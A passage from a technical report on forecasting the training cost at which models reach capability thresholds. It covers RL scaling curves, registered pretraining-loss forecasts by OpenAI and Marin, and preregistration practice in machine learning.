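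Reinforcement learning also requires compute to generate the attempts. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, so generation should account for a quarter of the operations. It takes a much larger share of the hardware because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used 80 chips per run, with 64 generating attempts and 16 training on them. Generation therefore took 80% of the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). A registration should name the unit, and also the chip if the unit is GPU-hours.

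Many attempts contribute nothing to training. Khatri and colleagues gave each problem 16 attempts and dropped any problem where all 16 had the same result, because their method uses only differences between attempts. If a model shows a behaviour once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of problems will have at least one success in 16 attempts. For a behaviour that rare, training on a few written examples may be far cheaper than reinforcement learning.

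### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out which training recipes keep improving with more compute. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 further problems from the same collection. The pass rate R after compute C followed

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

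R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

They fitted it to the early part of a run as follows:

1. Leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems, because results from this stage are often erratic.
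2. Try every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours.
3. Find the best B for each pair, and keep the combination with the smallest squared error.

The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run stayed close to that curve. Refitting to the whole run gave 0.655. A power law fitted to the same first half gave a ceiling of 1.0, although the pass rate was levelling off near 0.65. The S-curve also extrapolated well on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where the researchers fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000.

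Doubling the compute was an easier test than it sounds. On the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been close.

In several later experiments, Khatri and colleagues made the forecast at half the budget and then extended the run to check it. Pre-registration requires this order, but they did not register the forecasts or give intervals. They also fitted a separate curve for each model and left laws that include model size to future work.

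They ran one recipe three times to see how much the fit varies. The ceiling moved by at most 0.015 in either direction. They suggest 0.02 as a margin of error, though three runs are few for such an estimate.

Changing the recipe moved the ceiling much further. With an early version, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. With the final version, a larger batch raised it from 0.61 to 0.645. The recipe can also determine whether the model learns at all. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* reports that reinforcement learning raised the largest Delphi model's reward on hard maths problems from about 4% to 29%. The developers had to halve the recipe's default temperature, which controls how random the attempts are, because the reward signal collapsed at higher settings. A forecast of "never" therefore applies only to the recipe it was made for.

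### From the curve to a cost

Solving the S-curve for the compute at which the pass rate reaches a threshold R* gives

$$C^* = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{R^* - R_0}{A - R^*}\right)^{1/B}$$

The denominator is the distance from the threshold to the ceiling, so the compute needed to reach the threshold grows without limit as that distance shrinks. Suppose a hypothetical model starts at 0.10, the threshold is 0.55 and B is 1. The compute needed is 0.45/0.05 = 9 times C_mid with a ceiling of 0.60, and 15 times C_mid with a ceiling of 0.58. With a ceiling of 0.54, the model never reaches the threshold.

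A forecaster doesn't know the ceiling exactly. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and C_mid and B are somehow known, the three cases become:

| Best estimate of the ceiling | C* at that ceiling | 80% interval | Chance of never reaching 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9 C_mid | 6 to 18 C_mid | 0.6% |
| 0.58 | 15 C_mid | 8 to 100 C_mid | 7% |
| 0.54 | never | 29 C_mid to never | 69% |

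Lowering the estimate from 0.60 to 0.58 raises the upper end of the interval more than fivefold. A forecaster who registered only "15 C_mid" would omit both the long upper tail and the 7% chance of failure.

For the third row, a forecaster would normally draw thousands of plausible ceilings and solve for the compute each one requires, but the formula has no solution for ceilings below 0.55. If the forecaster drops those draws, the remaining ones give an interval of 16 to 250 C_mid. This interval is easy to mistake for an ordinary wide forecast, but it holds only if the model can reach the threshold, and the chance of that is 31%.

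A limited budget raises the chance of failure further. With an estimated ceiling of 0.58 and a budget of 50 C_mid, the chance of "not reached" is 15%. Slightly less than half of this comes from ceilings below the threshold. The rest comes from ceilings so little above it that the budget runs out first. The 80% interval therefore runs from 8 C_mid to "not reached". (The section on scoring explains how to score an outcome above the budget.)

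In the 100,000-hour run, a difference of 0.01 in the fitted ceiling changes whether a pass rate of 0.65 is predicted to be reachable. The curve fitted to the first half of the run was an excellent forecast of the pass rate, but its ceiling is 0.645, so it predicts that no amount of compute will reach 0.65. The curve fitted to the whole run has a ceiling of 0.655, so it predicts that a finite amount of compute will be enough.

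### How early the ceiling shows

A forecaster wants to know the ceiling early in a run, when the data constrain it least. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B twice, once on maths problems and once on maths and code. They fitted the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of each run. They then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as at step 200.

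The straight-line and S-curve fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with code levelled off on most tests, as the S-curve had predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests but less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested only on problems like the ones in training, and a dangerous behaviour may be less similar to the training problems than their tests were.

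These differences matter more when the curves are used to estimate the compute needed to reach a target score. For the maths run, the S-curve has a ceiling of 36%, so it predicts that the model will never reach 40% on AIME 2024, a maths competition. The straight line predicts that the model will reach 40% after about 11,000 GPU-hours.

The unit used to measure compute can change whether a target score is predicted to be reachable. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the S-curve for the run with code has a ceiling of 48.5% when compute is measured in GPU-hours, and it reaches 40% at about 13,000 GPU-hours. When compute is measured in training steps, the ceiling for the same run is 38%, so the curve never reaches 40%. Cheng and colleagues consider the conclusions from the two units similar, which is true for predicting scores. In two of their ten fits in GPU-hours, the ceiling came out at 100%,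 the highest value they allowed, so those runs give almost no information about where the ceiling is.

Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a simple model of how training shifts a language model between reasoning strategies. The derivation supports each formula only as an approximation over a limited stretch of training, so it gives no reason to trust a ceiling far beyond the data.

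Two other papers support this. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares curves with and without a ceiling for four models learning to look further ahead. The curve with a ceiling fitted clearly better for the three models nearest their ceilings. For the fourth, which had reached about 57% of its fitted ceiling, the two curves fitted about equally well. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses Khatri and colleagues' curve for theorem proving and measures compute as the number of attempts generated. The fitted ceiling changed by only 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data, but they treat it with caution because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

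One way around the problem is to forecast the score at a fixed amount of compute instead of the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes this approach because most of its runs were too short to level off. The score after a given amount of reinforcement learning correlated with the model's pretraining loss at between −0.93 and −0.99. This relationship could help a forecaster predict a larger model's score at several amounts of compute and find where it crosses the threshold.

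Averages are also easier to predict than single tests. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits the same S-shape to the progress of AI agents, but over hours of work on a task rather than training compute. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours accurately predicted the average over 134 tasks up to hour 12, and the fit improved as the average covered more tasks. A forecast about one behaviour has no averaging to smooth out the noise.

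Most of these extrapolations cover a factor of two or three in compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable extrapolations over a factor of up to 100, but they predict a version of the Elo rating used in chess. A forecaster would have to convert that rating into a score on a named test before using the extrapolations to estimate a cost.

### Midtraining the Delphi models

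Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a base model on a narrower mix of data. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* examines whether small Delphi models can predict how well larger ones will do after midtraining on mathematics. (Case 6 covers Marin's registered forecasts of pretraining loss.) The formula is

$$L = E + K\left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

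L is the loss on held-out mathematics at the end of midtraining, C is the compute of the base model before midtraining, and E, K and α are constants to fit. The analysis fits the formula separately for each combination of data mix and learning rate, using base models of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. It then compares the predictions with the actual losses of two larger models, at 10²¹ and 10²² operations. The larger one has about 33 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit.

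The predictions depend heavily on the largest model in the fit. They get worse without it, and the fit fails without several of the larger models. A version of the formula with no floor E predicts too low a loss at very large compute, so it would underestimate the compute needed to reach a threshold.

This is a test on larger models, which Khatri and colleagues' curves don't provide, but the quantity tested is a loss. Solving the formula for compute gives the amount of pretraining a base model needs for a fixed midtraining recipe to bring it to a target loss. Forecasting C* instead requires knowing how much midtraining a given base model needs.

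The analysis also fits curves to the early part of each midtraining run and predicts the loss at the end, which is closer to forecasting a cost. But the loss halfway through a run usually differs from the final loss of a run half as long, because developers tend to lower the learning rate towards the end. A forecaster would therefore need complete runs of several lengths at each model size, and could then use the 6ND rule to convert each run's length into compute.

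The held-out mathematics contained near-copies of training documents. *Decontaminated Endpoint Scaling Law (Compute Vs Final Loss)* refits the formula on three cleaned test sets, the strictest of which drops every document whose similarity to a training document is 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Contamination makes the fitted loss fall faster at large compute, because larger models reach a lower loss on text they have memorised. A forecaster who set the threshold on the original test set would therefore underestimate the compute needed to learn the mathematics.

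## Case 6: forecasts of pretraining results

Most of the forecasts so far were backtests, but pretraining developers have a strong reason to predict a result before starting, because a single run may take months and a large budget. The teams behind GPT-4 and Marin both made numerical forecasts for runs far larger than any they had fitted, then compared them with the outcomes. They forecast a loss or a test score at a fixed amount of compute, never a cost, so the lessons for fine-tuning are mostly about how to register and score a number.

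### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two kinds of forecast. One was for the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The researchers fitted

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where C is compute and c is the floor, to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and the curve matched the final loss closely.

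That is a very long extrapolation, but outsiders can check almost none of it. The code is private, and OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. OpenAI also published the forecast together with the result, and described the accuracy as high without stating an error.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Performance on a single problem can get worse as models grow, but an average over many problems was smoother:

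$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

P is a set of problems, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If the average on the left is 1, the typical pass rate is about 37%. This fit used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered the predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

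The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one that OpenAI plotted. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. A miss there is surprising, since high pass rates are the easiest to measure. The logarithm may be partly responsible, because a pass rate just two points lower, 97% instead of 99%, triples the quantity in the formula.

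The omitted problems matter more for safety. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so the method covers only problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore can't forecast a dangerous ability that small models never show, which is the problem Snell and colleagues tried to solve in Case 3. OpenAI also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models got worse as they grew but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

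As registrations, these forecasts are better than a backtest but weaker than a public record. OpenAI doesn't say where it kept the HumanEval predictions or who else could see them. It made them before training finished, possibly months into the run, so somebody could have looked at partial results first. Readers have to trust that nobody used those results. Neither forecast came with an interval.

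In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs began, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. It is unclear whether OpenAI has done so. In November 2026 it published the pretraining losses of its own models, up to GPT-6.2 and an unreleased successor. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposing this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. The published losses were measured on existing models, so they don't carry out the 2023 plan, but outsiders could now extrapolate from them to register a forecast for OpenAI's next model without the company's help.

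### Marin's registered losses

Marin trains its models in public. Its Delphi suite starts with a recipe that turns any compute budget into a model configuration. The team trained models with this recipe on small budgets, fitted a scaling law to the results, and registered a forecast of the final loss for a run of 10²³ operations. Marin reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, and that fitting the law took 300 times less compute than the run.

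*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes laws that can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. The 0.2% is the error for one run, and the 300 refers to compute, so the result is easy to overstate. The target had 25 billion parameters, and one of the Delphi models trained with about 300 times less compute has 6.7 billion. Measured in parameters, as in most of the cost laws in Case 2, that extrapolation covers a factor of less than 4.

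Marin's next registered forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252. Liang, a Marin founder, wrote in May that the team had launched the run about a month earlier. The final loss was lower than the forecast and, according to Hall, within 1% of it, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.252. A third model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters and trained on ten times as much text. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball also finished within 1% of its target.

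A loss below 2.252 is good news about the model but is still a forecasting error, so "beat" is the wrong word for judging the forecast. Marin would presumably not have celebrated the same error in the other direction. Without an interval, nobody can say whether a miss of up to 1% should have been surprising. For a dangerous behaviour, a model that "beat" the forecast would need fewer examples than predicted, which is the worse way to be wrong.

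Marin's accuracy also depends on which models it chooses to train. Dial, who led the design of the 535-billion-parameter model that followed, writes that a registered forecast is meaningful only if the team is confident the architecture will scale predictably. The two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had shown no sudden jumps in loss, so a very different design had to offer a larger benefit to justify the risk. The team also looked for instabilities before launch. In one small test, an optimizer setting looked fine until the team raised a learning rate by 20%, when the largest gradient spike rose from about 6 to about 60 times the median.

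Marin did not do this preparation for its earlier 32-billion-parameter run. Hall recalls that the team guessed the training settings, ran into loss spikes and had to change the architecture partway through. A forecast for that run would have been void or badly wrong. A developer can avoid models whose loss is hard to predict, but someone forecasting how easily a model learns to help with cyberattacks can't switch to a more predictable behaviour.

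### The 535-billion-parameter run

In a public GitHub thread, Marin predicted its largest run's score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the prediction came from runs 300 times smaller. It adds that the prediction was a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training.

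Letting the team change the recipe whenever it finds something better makes the forecast much harder to score, because a better result than predicted then doesn't show whether the scaling law was right. Dial marks two changes to the data mix and two increases in context length during the run. A stricter registration would have listed the planned changes, forecast the loss with them included, and stated what would happen to the forecast if the team made any others.

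Li and Liu's competing forecast for the same run, the conditional forecast mentioned earlier, did have an interval. They made it with TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, using four smaller Marin runs and five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large run. They also archived Marin's official scaling law, fitted to the same four small runs, so they could compare the two forecasts.

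| Forecast | Mean absolute error on 14 later measurements | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, small runs and start of the large run | 0.0216 | contained all 14 |
| Marin's official law, small runs only | 0.0576 | none |
| TabPFN, small runs only | 0.0788 | not reported here |

TabPFN beat the official law because it was also given the start of the large run. When both had only the small runs, the official law did better. In a backtest on seven Delphi runs, Li and Liu found that adding the first 20% of a run more than halved the average error, though it helped on only four of the seven. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, did slightly better with the same information.

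Covering 14 out of 14 outcomes is less impressive than it looks. Well-calibrated 90% intervals would cover all 14 about 23% of the time even if the outcomes were independent. These outcomes are neighbouring points on one fairly smooth curve, so they are closer to a single outcome. Li and Liu also acknowledge that they settled the scoring rules after the first two measurements had arrived, although they had already frozen the forecast.

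Their scores stop at the crash, but training continued, and Dial reports that it finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Both forecasts therefore have an outcome, and the changes to the data mix are now the main obstacle to scoring them fairly.

### Forecasts with quantiles

Two other methods from 2026 forecast test scores and attach probabilities to them. Prescriptive Scaling, by Zhang, Jin, Syrgkanis and Kakade, asks what accuracy developers can reach from a given amount of pretraining compute, using the post-training methods of the time. Post-training covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The method takes the test scores of many released models and fits a curve that about 98% of them should fall below:

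$$q(z) = y_0 + h\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the fit sets the four constants. β cannot be negative, so more compute never lowers the curve. The fit minimises a smoothed version of the pinball loss at τ = 0.98. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction* is an outside check of *Prescriptive Scaling* that rebuilds the estimator from its equations and reruns the original code on the released test scores.

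The researchers tested the method by fitting the curve to earlier generations of models and comparing it with later ones. The curve was mostly stable across tasks, except in mathematical reasoning, where the best attainable accuracy kept rising, so a forecast based on older models would have been too low. This was a backtest, and nobody registered the curves in advance. Splitting the data by date still makes it a fairly demanding backtest, because later developers had post-training methods that earlier ones lacked.

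The curve reflects the best results from many developers rather than one named recipe, as does the lowest cost that anyone will have published by a deadline. If a threshold is well above the curve for a model's compute, that is some evidence that nobody will reach it soon by fine-tuning. But the curve doesn't show how much post-training the best models received, so it can't be used to estimate the fine-tuning cost. Solving it for compute gives only the pretraining needed before a score becomes attainable.

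The other method, from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), trains a small network to predict a model's later test accuracy from its earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. Its 80% ranges contained 74.9% of outcomes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges needed to be only about 12% wider to reach 80%. That is good calibration compared with Snell and colleagues' 90% intervals, which contained two of four outcomes. But this is also a backtest, and 74.9% is an average, so the ranges may have been much too narrow on some tasks.

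Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They showed forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, and asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles at eight later points. The forecasters included 11 language models, which could also read each run's settings, description and code. The team froze and hashed the main test sets before any evaluation. But the runs had already finished and their logs were public, so these were still not registered forecasts.

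The main scores use only the medians and divide each error by the error of a baseline that repeats the last observed value. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model's typical error was 34% of the baseline's, and the best curve-fitting method's was 38%. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, which are much noisier, these figures rose to 57% and 87%. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

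Zhao and colleagues also found that adding records of related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%. Published learning curves for similar behaviours could probably help a forecaster of fine-tuning cost in the same way. But every forecast in their test starts a fifth of the way through the run, which is too late for a registration that must precede all training on the target model.

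### Why a 0.2% error in loss can be a large error in cost

Delphi forecast pretraining loss to within a fraction of a percent, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning cost will soon be as predictable, partly because even a poor forecast of loss can have a small percentage error. Suppose, with invented constants, that a pretraining run ends at a loss of 2.25, the floor is 1.75, and the loss above the floor falls with compute to the power 0.1. A model trained with 300 times less compute would then have a loss of about 2.63, and a forecaster who predicted no improvement from the extra compute would be only 17% too high. An error of 0.2% is still very good, at about 1% of the 0.38 improvement.

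The other difficulty is that Marin only had to read the loss off the curve, whereas a cost forecaster has to run the curve backwards, which magnifies errors. To compare the invented pretraining run with fine-tuning, take a fine-tuning run with the same target loss of 2.25, only 0.05 above its floor, and an exponent of 0.2. If the true curve is slightly higher than the forecast one, the forecaster underestimates the cost by these factors:

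| Error in the forecast loss | Pretraining compute | Fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.09 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 20 |

So a 1% error, the margin Marin reports for its mixture-of-experts runs, could be harmless in one forecast and ruin another. The fine-tuning column is much worse because its target is close to the floor. A forecaster who can choose the threshold should consider how far it is from the floor.

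Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss might be of little use for predicting what fine-tuning can do. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses in OpenAI's data, though GPT-5.2 is almost three years newer, and infers that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its tokenizer and had little held-out data. Still, somebody who had correctly forecast GPT-5.2's pretraining loss in 2023 might reasonably have expected a model about as capable as GPT-4.

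Marin's method for predicting benchmark scores is more useful for forecasting fine-tuning cost than its loss forecasts are. The smaller Delphi models score near chance on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval, but the probability they give to correct answers improves smoothly with compute. Marin extrapolates that probability, then converts it into a test score using a curve fitted to other developers' models. A fine-tuning forecaster could likewise measure the probability a small model gives to the target behaviour after 100, 200 and 400 examples, well before the model produces it. The forecaster would still have to work out what probability corresponds to the threshold, and a conversion fitted to other models may not hold for a frontier model.

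## Case 7: Preregistration of studies in machine learning

The teams behind GPT-4 and Marin each registered a number, whereas researchers who preregister a study usually register a plan. Before running the experiment, they write down their hypotheses, design and analysis, and store the document somewhere that records the date. Their prediction is often only a direction, such as "larger models will need fewer fine-tuning examples". That would come true whether the number needed fell from 1,600 to 1,500 or to 15, so a developer would learn little from it.

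A cost forecast needs both a number to score and a plan fixed in advance, so that the forecaster can't pick a flattering recipe or threshold after seeing the result.

### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first study registries in the 1960s, originally to help recruit participants. As Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) recount in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, preregistration in today's sense began in parapsychology. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of a new journal in that field, introduced a rule that experimenters should state their hypotheses and outline their experiments before starting. The World Medical Association now requires researchers to register every clinical study in a public database before recruiting the first participant.

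Psychologists adopted preregistration more widely after the early 2010s, when many of their published findings failed to replicate. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% admitted to "harking", which means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first.

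They think machine learning researchers do something similar when they search over training settings until they get the result they want. They propose stating the range of settings in advance. If good settings are hard to guess, researchers can register the search procedure instead. A forecaster of fine-tuning cost could register "the best of 64 random combinations from these ranges" rather than a single learning rate.

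### The NeurIPS workshops

The first trial in the field was a small one at a computer vision conference in 2019. Hernández-García describes presenting a preregistered paper at it in *ICCV workshop on pre-registration in computer vision*. A larger trial followed at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2020. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) wanted to change what the field rewards. They argue in *The pre-registration experiment* that researchers gain most from beating the best existing score, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time rediscovering them.

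Authors submitted papers with no experimental results, only a protocol that they would follow if the reviewers accepted the paper. The reviewers therefore had to judge the argument and the design. Psychologists call this format a registered report. Hofman and colleagues point out that it is harder to organise than ordinary preregistration, because somebody has to find qualified reviewers, whereas a time stamp needs only a third party to record it.

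The workshop's published volume, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (PMLR, 2020), contains 23 full papers. Seven of the workshop's eight contributed talks have a paper of the same title in the volume. The eighth, on antagonistic agents in games, may have led to a paper elsewhere or under another title. Seven out of eight is a good completion rate, but organisers tend to give talks to the strongest proposals, so the rate for all accepted proposals could be lower.

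NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, which announces a second round in 2021, describes the 2020 pilot as successful. Proposals for the second round could be up to five pages long, and NeurIPS's *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021) recommends adding at most four pages for the experiments afterwards. Søgaard and colleagues wrote that the 2019 and 2021 workshops did not yet seem to have led to publications or a change in practice, but noted that papers from the 2021 workshop were forthcoming. dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists the volume containing those papers.

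Completed papers show that the format is workable. Whether it achieved the organisers' aim depends on how often those papers report that the authors' idea failed, compared with ordinary papers on similar topics.

### Proposals for language research and predictive modelling

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) preregister their studies too. At the time, they found only four papers in the field's main archive that used the term, and only two of those shared a preregistration of their own. They drew up lists of questions for different types of paper. Authors of an experiment would state their hypotheses, what they will vary and measure, the parameter settings, the data and how they will split it, and the analysis. Before studying a system's errors, they would also write down which errors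 they expect and how many judges will assess the output.

They prefer registered reports to simple preregistration. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan first and may catch a flaw before anyone has paid for the experiment. If they accept the plan, the journal publishes the study whatever the result. This would be useful for fine-tuning large models, where a reviewer who noticed that a plan had no search budget could keep a very expensive run from being wasted.

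Hofman and colleagues designed a preregistration protocol for predictive modelling, in which researchers train a model to predict an outcome from data. It has two stages because researchers can't describe their final model before they have trained any. In the first stage, before training, they register the question, the outcome variable, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They then train and compare models freely. In the second stage, before using the test data, they register the final model and any changes to what they registered earlier. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the protocol, links to forms that researchers can copy into their own code repository.

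To see how people would use the protocol, the team watched six PhD students apply it in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. The students received the training data in advance with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could examine each variable but not how the predictors related to the outcomes.

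Some students found it hard to commit. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, predicting a category and predicting a number. Another registered a way of filling in missing values and later decided a different one was better, but kept to the original because of the protocol. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure, and four of them mentioned that it discourages people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing results. But when the team asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described steps that would have reused the test data, which the protocol is meant to prevent.

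The pilot had no comparison group, and the researchers repeatedly reminded the students to commit to their choices. It therefore shows where people struggle but not how much the protocol reduces bias, especially when people use it unsupervised.

The two stages suit a forecast of fine-tuning cost. Before fine-tuning any small model, the forecaster would register the threshold, the recipe and the grid of data sizes. After the small runs, but before anyone fine-tunes the large model, the forecaster would register the formula, the predicted number of examples and the interval. In the invented case from the introduction, where the forecast was 400 examples and the outcome was 3,200, the researcher rescued the method by changing the formula, the threshold or the number of passes. The first stage rules out changing the threshold or the number of passes, which is part of the recipe, and the second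 rules out changing the formula.

### Objections and replies

Søgaard and colleagues offer arguments rather than data, and note that there has been surprisingly little research on whether preregistration increases trust in science. They wrote their paper as a debate between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it.

Socart first objects that much good research has no hypothesis to register. He cites a 2019 study of a multilingual language model, which found that knowledge transferred between languages, even across different scripts, and worked best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known in advance which differences between languages would matter. Zeny replies that work like this is exploratory and needs no registration, and that researchers may revise a plan if they report the changes. Socart answers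 that reviewers would come to trust registered work more, which would push students towards safe, predictable projects.

The complaint has little force against forecasts of fine-tuning cost, because the forecaster can explore freely in the small-model runs and has to register only the prediction about the large model.

A more serious problem is that researchers can run quick experiments before they register. A clinical trial clearly starts when the first patient receives treatment, but a language researcher usually works with public data and can have a result the same day. Socart imagines Hippocrates examining ten soldiers with brain injuries and then registering only whichever of two hypotheses the cases support. Zeny suggests requiring registration before data collection. Socart objects that few language papers collect new data, and Zeny replies that more of them should.

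The new model serves as the new data for a forecast of fine-tuning cost. Outsiders can't run the experiment before the model's release, but the developer's staff may have access months earlier. A developer forecasting for its own model should therefore register the forecast before it has a checkpoint good enough to fine-tune.

The third objection is that registering a hypothesis doesn't make it a good one. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that preregistration makes research more transparent without improving the theory behind it. Hofman and colleagues add that researchers can register a measure of success that has little to do with success in practice. Registration may even make hypotheses worse if researchers choose ones that are nearly certain to come true. A proper scoring rule partly solves this for numerical forecasts, because a forecaster who gives an enormous interval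 to be safe gets a poor score. The score doesn't show whether the threshold was relevant, though, so readers still have to judge that.

Socart also argues that registration could worsen the problems it is supposed to solve. Researchers who have publicly committed to a prediction may work harder to defend it. This is a good reason for someone other than the forecaster to run the fine-tuning. Socart's second worry is that a competitor can register an idea first, discourage everyone else and then never run the study. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reply that registries allow private entries, which authors can reveal later.

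Negative results are also harder to establish than positive ones. A researcher can show that a technique works by finding one version that works, but would have to try every version to show that it doesn't. Zeny accepts this and claims only that reviewers would judge negative results more fairly if they accepted studies in advance. Fine-tuning cost has the same asymmetry, so a measured n* is only an upper bound.

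Bell and Kampman suggest a partial answer from psychology, the multiverse analysis, in which researchers report the result for every reasonable combination of choices, rather than the single combination a registered plan covers. With a small model, a team could measure the cost under dozens of recipes and show how widely it varies, but this would probably be too expensive for a frontier model.

Søgaard and colleagues recommend requiring preregistration only for confirmatory work where a false positive could do serious harm, such as in medical or legal applications. They add that pretraining very large language models should perhaps be included, because few people can repeat it. Both reasons apply to a claim that a dangerous behaviour takes at least 10,000 examples to train, because a developer might release a model on the strength of that claim and outsiders may be unable to check it.

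### Scoring the data instead of the direction

Smith, Zheng and Gelman (2022), in *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, criticise the usual way of judging a registered prediction. Researchers predict that an effect will be positive, run the study, and check whether the effect is statistically significant. This check gives a yes or no answer and doesn't measure how far the data are from what the researchers expected.

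Their alternative starts with a pilot study:

1. Fit a predictive model to part of the pilot data.
2. Measure how well it predicts the rest of the pilot data.
3. Measure how well the same model predicts the data from the new experiment.
4. Repeat with other parts of the pilot data, and compare the two sets of errors.

In the simplest version the score is

$$\text{average error on new data} - \text{average error on held-out pilot data}$$

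If the model predicts both the pilot data and the new data badly, the model is poor. If it predicts only the new data badly, something has changed between the two studies.

They tried this on a registered experiment in which players repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a shared pot. They hypothesized that cooperation would hold up best when the network of players changed quickly. The usual test confirmed this, with an effect of 0.22 (p = 0.0001), compared with 0.14 in the pilot data. Players cooperated 86% of the time in the experiment and only 53% of the time in the pilot, but the test did not show this difference. It also did not show that the new players behaved more predictably, which the new method found. The model fitted to the pilot data predicted them slightly better than it predicted the pilot's own players.

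Before computing these scores, Smith and colleagues resampled the new data so that both datasets had the same overall rate of cooperation. This let them compare patterns of behaviour fairly, but it removed the largest difference between the studies. A cost forecaster shouldn't make a similar adjustment, because they are trying to predict the overall level of cost.

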